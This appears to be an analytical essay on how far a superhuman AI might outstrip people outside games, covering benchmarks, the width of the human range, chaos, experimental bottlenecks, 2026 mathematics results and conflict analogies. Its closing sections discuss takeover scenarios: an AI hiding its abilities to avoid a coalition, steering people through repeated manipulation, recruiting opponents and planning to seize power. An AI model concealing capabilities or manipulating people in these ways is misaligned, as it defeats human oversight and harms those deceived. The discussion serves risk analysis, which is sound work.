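People have to choose between breadth and depth because learning takes time. Someone who splits 20,000 hours of study between two fields has 10,000 for each, and the GPQA results for outsiders show that little of a scientist's training carries over to a neighbouring science. An AI developer trains one model on all these fields and then runs as many copies as it likes. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% across biology, physics and chemistry, which few if any people could match.

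The evidence outside exam questions is more mixed. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations to compare AI with professionals who had an average of 14 years of experience. Margondai and colleagues report that graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the professionals' in just under half of cases. No single person could do nearly as well across all 44 occupations, but an employer would still, on average, have done slightly better with a specialist in each one. In another study they describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, so the study provides little evidence of how the system compares with the right specialist.

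General models still seem to lack some specialist knowledge. *Pre-Flight* (2026) tests 44 models on 300 questions about aviation operations. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7% in June 2026, against roughly 95% for experts, though the expert figure is an informal estimate. The same model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate science, which is higher than specialists score. Few people would have predicted this contrast from the difficulty of the two subjects. The top score on Pre-Flight had risen by only about eight points since the start of 2025.

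The models fail most of the time on harder specialist work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, built a benchmark from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and materials science, and the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be very hard for the best models, so a low score was to be expected. If the fields counted equally, a person who solved every task in one field and none in the others would score 9%. The model has broader ability than this hypothetical specialist, but the specialist would still be better at work in their own field, such as chip design.

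General models are stronger in some fields than others, but the differences are small by human standards. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index and trailed it by three on software engineering, which is less than three months of progress. Two human experts in different fields can each be years of study behind in the other's subject.

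For AI, the trade-off between breadth and depth is mostly a matter of computing power. Larger models hold more knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues found, but they need more computing power for every answer. A small model can devote its limited capacity to one task. Lightning Rod, which sells such models, says that its forecasting model runs on a single graphics chip and performs about as well as much larger general models. If the company is right, a buyer who only wants forecasts gains nothing by paying for a model that also knows unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

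## What the evidence implies for superhuman AI

AI systems now outperform the best people at chess, in programming contests and on exam questions spanning several sciences. The advantage a far more capable system would have in science, business or war is harder to estimate, because nobody can score performance in those fields the way they can in chess. Some writers expect the advantage to be wider outside games, where a better reasoner has many more options to choose from. Others expect it to be smaller, because results there often depend on unpredictable events or on experiments that can't be sped up.

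### More options than chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that almost no real situation is as restricted as a game, not even chess played by real people in a real room. The note *Real is rich* sets out this view and lists ways to win at chess without playing better moves. A player could bribe the opponent with candy, drug them, switch pieces while they look away, or tamper with the cameras to make them appear to have cheated.

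A companion note, *Rich domain*, defines a situation as rich if people can't search all the best strategies and can't easily prove that some outcome is impossible. It ranks noughts and crosses between real people as richer than Go as an abstract game. A careful child can always force a draw on paper, but that guarantee doesn't hold between real people. The limit on a stronger player's advantage may therefore disappear once actions outside the game become possible.

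Extra options favour the stronger reasoner mainly if it can tell which ones are worth considering. The more options there are at each step, the fewer extra steps ahead a given advantage in computing power lets a search look. Defenders also have more options, such as locking the door or checking the cameras. *Real is rich* claims only that people should give at least a one in three chance that they couldn't foresee all of a superintelligence's strategies. They might still be able to stop a strategy they hadn't foreseen.

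*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that chess engines rediscovered many of the openings people already played, and beat people by doing familiar things, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, more consistently. This is weak evidence about less constrained situations, because the rules of chess leave little room for unfamiliar strategies. But it suggests that a stronger reasoner can have an overwhelming advantage without doing anything its opponents would find mysterious.

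### The width of the human range

Yudkowsky (2008) also thinks that people exaggerate the differences between human minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence as a line that extends far to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. The two people are almost at the same point because their brains have the same parts. If AI moves along this line at a steady pace, it will take a long time to reach the "village idiot" and then pass Einstein almost immediately.

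AI Impacts, a research group, tested this prediction by recording how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks. The figures below come from AI Impacts (2020), AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* and Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015).

| Task | Part of the human range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than anyone | about 50 years |
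| Draughts (checkers) | respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner to better than anyone | over 30 years |
| Backgammon | most of the range | about 20 years |
| Recognizing images (ImageNet) | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | weaker champion to better than the best | 2 to 3 years |

The chess record is the most detailed. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, roughly that of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest rating any person had achieved. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. These figures imply that programs gained an average of about 43 points a year within the human range and 47 points a year above it, so they improved at about the same rate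 in both. The 1957 figure is doubtful because AI Impacts could not trace its source.

Other cases went faster. The last two rows of the table cover only part of the range, so their short times are less surprising. But at the International Olympiad in Informatics, AI went from about average to ahead of every contestant in about two years. Progress in Go was slow and then sudden. Alexander (2017) recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that the best program in 1997 beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol.

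Crossing times are also an imperfect measure of how wide the human range is, because they depend on the pace of progress too. A narrow range can take decades to cross if hardly anyone is working on it, longer than the two years a wide range can take if companies spend enough. It is better to compare the human range with the progress made below and above it. In chess, the range from 800 to the highest human rating, 2882, is about three times as long as the distance programs had gone beyond it by 2020. Nobody knows how much further chess ratings can go, so we can't say what share of the whole scale people occupy.

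A more basic objection, from a comment on Grace's article, is that chess ratings reflect both general intelligence and years of training. If most of the difference between a champion and a beginner comes from training, the human range in chess could be wide while the range of general intelligence is narrow. The research on expertise supports this objection, since knowledge and practice usually explained more of the variation in skill than general ability did. The time AI took to cross the human range in chess is therefore poor evidence about how quickly it would cross the range of general ability.

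Some of the evidence for a wide human range has a similar weakness. AI Impacts notes that in one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. On a test that hard, a modest difference in ability can produce a very large ratio between scores.

Yudkowsky's argument from the similarity of human brains isn't secure either. AI Impacts replies that every generation inherits new harmful mutations, so people would vary in intelligence however hard it was to improve on the best human brain. Similarly, breaking a random part makes a machine worse even if the machine was hard to design. Alexander finds this explanation incomplete and suggests that people may be very far above other animals. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200.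 An AI that started from zero and improved by four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in 5 years and Einstein in 50, spending most of that time in the human range.

Grace gives a reason general AI might still cross the range faster than chess programs did. Those programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. Among people, brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and doubling brain size would increase it by about seven standard deviations. That suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which Grace very roughly converts to 300 Elo points by assuming that each standard deviation of intelligence adds half a standard deviation of chess skill. If we replace that half with 0.22, the average correlation between intelligence and chess skill found in later research, the gain would be about 130 points, still nearly twice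 what Thompson and colleagues found for a doubling of computing power in chess. But nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, so even this lower estimate is a guess.

The dispute assumes that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that assumption and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If it is right, an AI system may be above the human range in one ability and below it in another for years, and the date on which it "passes Einstein" has no clear meaning.

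### Goals that take years

The main argument for a smaller advantage outside games is that greater intelligence helps less with long-term decisions. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they expect its abilities to help it much less in setting strategies for companies or countries. The further ahead a reasoner looks, the more the outcome depends on things it can't know. Eventually its best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, which a weaker reasoner can also use.

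Barak and Edelman add that people would have AI's help when competing with AI. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. Both have excellent software and product designs, so the all-AI firm leads only in strategy, where they think superior intelligence helps least.

Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men at military enlistment as evidence. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a large company depended mainly on quick reasoning, companies would hire their leaders from the top 0.1%.

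In the same data, however, chief executives' average scores rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest companies listed to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest. Ability therefore seems to matter in these jobs, or at least in getting them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that companies may accept somewhat lower ability in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. It concludes that the difference in skill between AI and people may be smaller than expected, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

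Chess also weakens the idea that people with AI tools will keep up with AI alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. If running a company requires abilities that AI lacks, a human chief executive would remain useful for longer than a human chess partner, but that argument depends on those abilities, not on how far ahead the executive plans.

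Training is another obstacle to AI with long-range skill. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when they lead to success. If any step can lead to a dead end, very few attempts at a long plan succeed, so the system almost never gets a reward to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible when running a company. Developers have used reinforcement learning successfully well beyond games, including to train models that reason at length. But even the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 is far shorter than a plan that takes five years.

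An AI system has to recognize which long-range plan will work before trying it, and having thousands of candidates is of little use if it can't. One reader's objection to the essay therefore puts too much of the burden on Barak and Edelman. The reader argued that AI needs only one long-range plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that every such plan would fail.

### Prediction in chaotic systems

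In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, which limits prediction no matter how intelligent the predictor is. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the limit for a ball bouncing between three round disks. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike the curved disk at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles and drift apart on the way to the next disk. If the disks have radius R and are a distance L apart, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least 2L/R. With a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm, the factor is at least 5.

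A player who knows the ball's starting position to within ε can therefore predict at most

$$N = \frac{\ln(2\text{ cm}/\varepsilon)}{\ln 5}$$

bounces before the uncertainty is as large as a disk's radius.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces predicted, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
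| 0.1 nanometres (about the size of an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement lets a player predict only 4.3 more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position much more precisely than the size of an atom without making its speed uncertain, so no player can predict more than about 12 bounces.

The gap between two players follows the same pattern as in search. A player who measures to the nearest millimetre and one who measures to the nearest micrometre can both predict the first bounce. Only the more precise player can predict the fifth, and neither can predict the tenth.

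In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give the weather as a more familiar example. After about ten days, detailed simulations are less accurate than looking up the usual weather for the place and season. Better reasoners can still gain something beyond this limit by predicting averages and patterns, though in some systems these also change unpredictably. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically too, with small differences growing in less than a second. Heninger and Johnson infer that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than some writers fear, because it couldn't simulate someone's exact reaction to every possible sentence.

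But controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim for ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that control usually works this way. LessWrong commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* make the same point about plans, since a capable planner would look for a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable events. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply just as well to people, who nevertheless build cities in places with unpredictable weather.

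Frequent corrections can also replace extreme precision. To plan 12 bounces in advance, a pinball player would need to know the ball's position to within an atom's width. A player who could measure the position to the nearest millimetre and nudge the ball after every bounce could keep it between the disks indefinitely, because the error would grow to only about 5 millimetres before the next correction. A manipulator who talks to someone every day has the same advantage over one who must choose every sentence in advance. AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable.

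Steering stops working when contact is lost, and an opponent who can also push the ball may undo each nudge even if they can't predict any further ahead. Chaos rules out the long, precise chain of manipulation in which one well-chosen remark leads to disaster months later, but it is much weaker evidence against manipulation by an AI system that watches what happens and adjusts.

### Experiments, data and institutions

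Learning the rules of even a perfectly predictable world can take a long time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that factors other than intelligence often limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them. Laws, habits and clinical trials delay the use of discoveries.

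Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of research and six of trials. An AI that did all the research instantly would still need six years for the trials, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. To do that, AI would have to shorten the trials as well, or find so many better drugs that far more of them passed.

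Amodei replies to the argument from bottlenecks that intelligence can gradually find ways around them. A better experimental method might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals. An AI system could also design instruments that collect data faster, or run many experiments at once. Such methods help wherever more data means more knowledge, so they help less with chaotic systems.

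Bottlenecks can slow everyone's progress without removing the stronger reasoner's advantage. If each experiment takes a year, choosing the right one matters more, because a scientist with weaker ideas can't catch up by making many more attempts. The time each experiment takes is the most important factor in predicting how quickly AI will cure diseases, but predicting which of two rival companies will find a cure first also requires looking at how often each company's experiments succeed.

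Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of change. Like Amodei, they don't treat clinical trials as a permanent obstacle. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some trials and whether regulators could work differently. They differ from him mainly in expecting institutional reform, rather than greater intelligence, to remove most such obstacles.

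They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Leading conferences reject most papers by people too, so the result would be more informative if the reviewers had also judged human papers. METR's pilot studies also suggest a gap, though METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Such a gap could mean that AI has a lasting weakness, or only that open-ended abilities arrive later because developers find them harder to train.

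Earlier predictions from the same school have had mixed success. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The forecasting prediction is still unsettled, because by summer 2026 the best AI systems had only matched the professionals on Metaculus.

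### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics has almost none of these limits. A mathematician needs no laboratory, a computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time. Mathematics is therefore a test of how large AI's advantage can become when success depends almost entirely on reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work. In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solved half of another prize problem. The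 other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, also came in November.

A larger collection of results better shows how often AI succeeds. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The three withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

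If the company chose problems because nobody had solved them, people's success rate on them was zero from the start, just as an AI model's is on questions chosen because it fails them. The nine-point gap therefore doesn't measure the model's lead over people. Experts may have tried for decades to solve some of the problems, while others may have interested hardly anyone. A fairer comparison would give mathematicians and the model a random sample of the problems and equal time to solve them. Even without that comparison, 372 results from a single model in one release is far more than any person could produce.

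The failures are just as hard to interpret. If the model had an independent 9% chance of solving each problem, 50 attempts at each would solve more than 99% of them. If it could solve 9% of the problems every time and the others never, more attempts would add nothing. METR's software tasks were closer to the second pattern, since a model's attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. But the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents working together, which is very different from repeating the same prompt. The 91% of problems without a result show that there was a limit to what the model could solve at that level of effort, but they give little idea of how many more it could solve with greater effort.

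These successes weaken the view that AI is ahead only on long routine work, because famous open problems usually require an idea that generations of experts have missed. They are consistent with Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to do well at work that others can judge as soon as it is finished. They also don't narrow the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, since proofs are the clearest example of checkable work. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

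People also contributed to some of the most striking results. A committee of outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge went beyond OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result by proving, with a great deal of help from AI, that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force, as Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. In November 2026, skilled people working with AI could still produce a stronger theorem than a company's agents had published two months earlier. Teams of humans and chess engines were also once ahead of engines alone, but they later lost that lead.

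### Conflict and the limits of game analogies

In the handicap matches, grandmasters with an extra knight lost to an engine in blitz but did much better with more time. These results suggest that enough extra resources can make up for lower skill, and that people can badly misjudge how much is enough until the stronger side has practised playing from behind. We can't use the number of pieces to estimate how many soldiers, factories or computers people would need in a conflict with AI.

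A chess player also starts with a fixed set of pieces and can gain stronger ones only by promoting pawns. Outside chess, a capable competitor can earn money, build machines or invent new ones. If one side starts with 1% of its rival's resources and grows by 50% a year while the rival grows by 3%, it catches up in about twelve years. The early handicap then matters less than the growth rates, but those depend on the same experiments and institutions that slow down science. The side that starts with more resources could also use them before the smaller side has grown.

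Both chess players see the whole board and know who their opponent is. In a real conflict, one side may conceal its abilities or the conflict itself, and there may be more than two sides. A puzzle from game theory shows how much these two differences can matter. Three people shoot at the same time in each round, and each aims at the more dangerous of the other two. The best shot always hits, the second hits 80% of the time and the third 50%. Both weaker shooters aim at the best one in the first round, so the best shot survives the whole contest only 5% of the time, while the worst survives 90% of the time.

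If the best shooter has convinced the two weaker players that they have nothing to fear, they aim at each other first, and the best shooter survives 90% of the time with the same accuracy as before. An AI system known to be dangerous might therefore face a coalition of governments, companies and other AI systems, while one that hid its abilities might face no opposition until late. It might also win over some of the people who would have opposed it, whereas a chess engine cannot recruit its opponent's pieces.

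Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI model, whereas a chess engine plays as one player. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines ten trillion copies with the abilities of unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed. They couldn't predict the weather a month ahead, but they would still do far more than humanity can. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. An amateur who learned one method of attack used it to beat several superhuman Go programs, and a thousand copies of any of those programs would have had the same weakness.

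The handicap engines learned from hundreds of thousands of games, and losing had no consequences for them. An AI system planning to seize power would have less opportunity to practise, which favours people. It could run simulations, but it would have no record of earlier real-world attempts and might get only one chance. However, people would have no experience of defending against such a system either.

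No one can convert a rating lead in one game into a chance of winning outside that game. The same two people can be far apart at chess, close together in a game decided mostly by luck, and evenly matched at noughts and crosses, with no change in their intelligence. A rating summarizes the results of many games between similar players under fixed rules, and no such results exist for conflicts between humanity and a superhuman AI.
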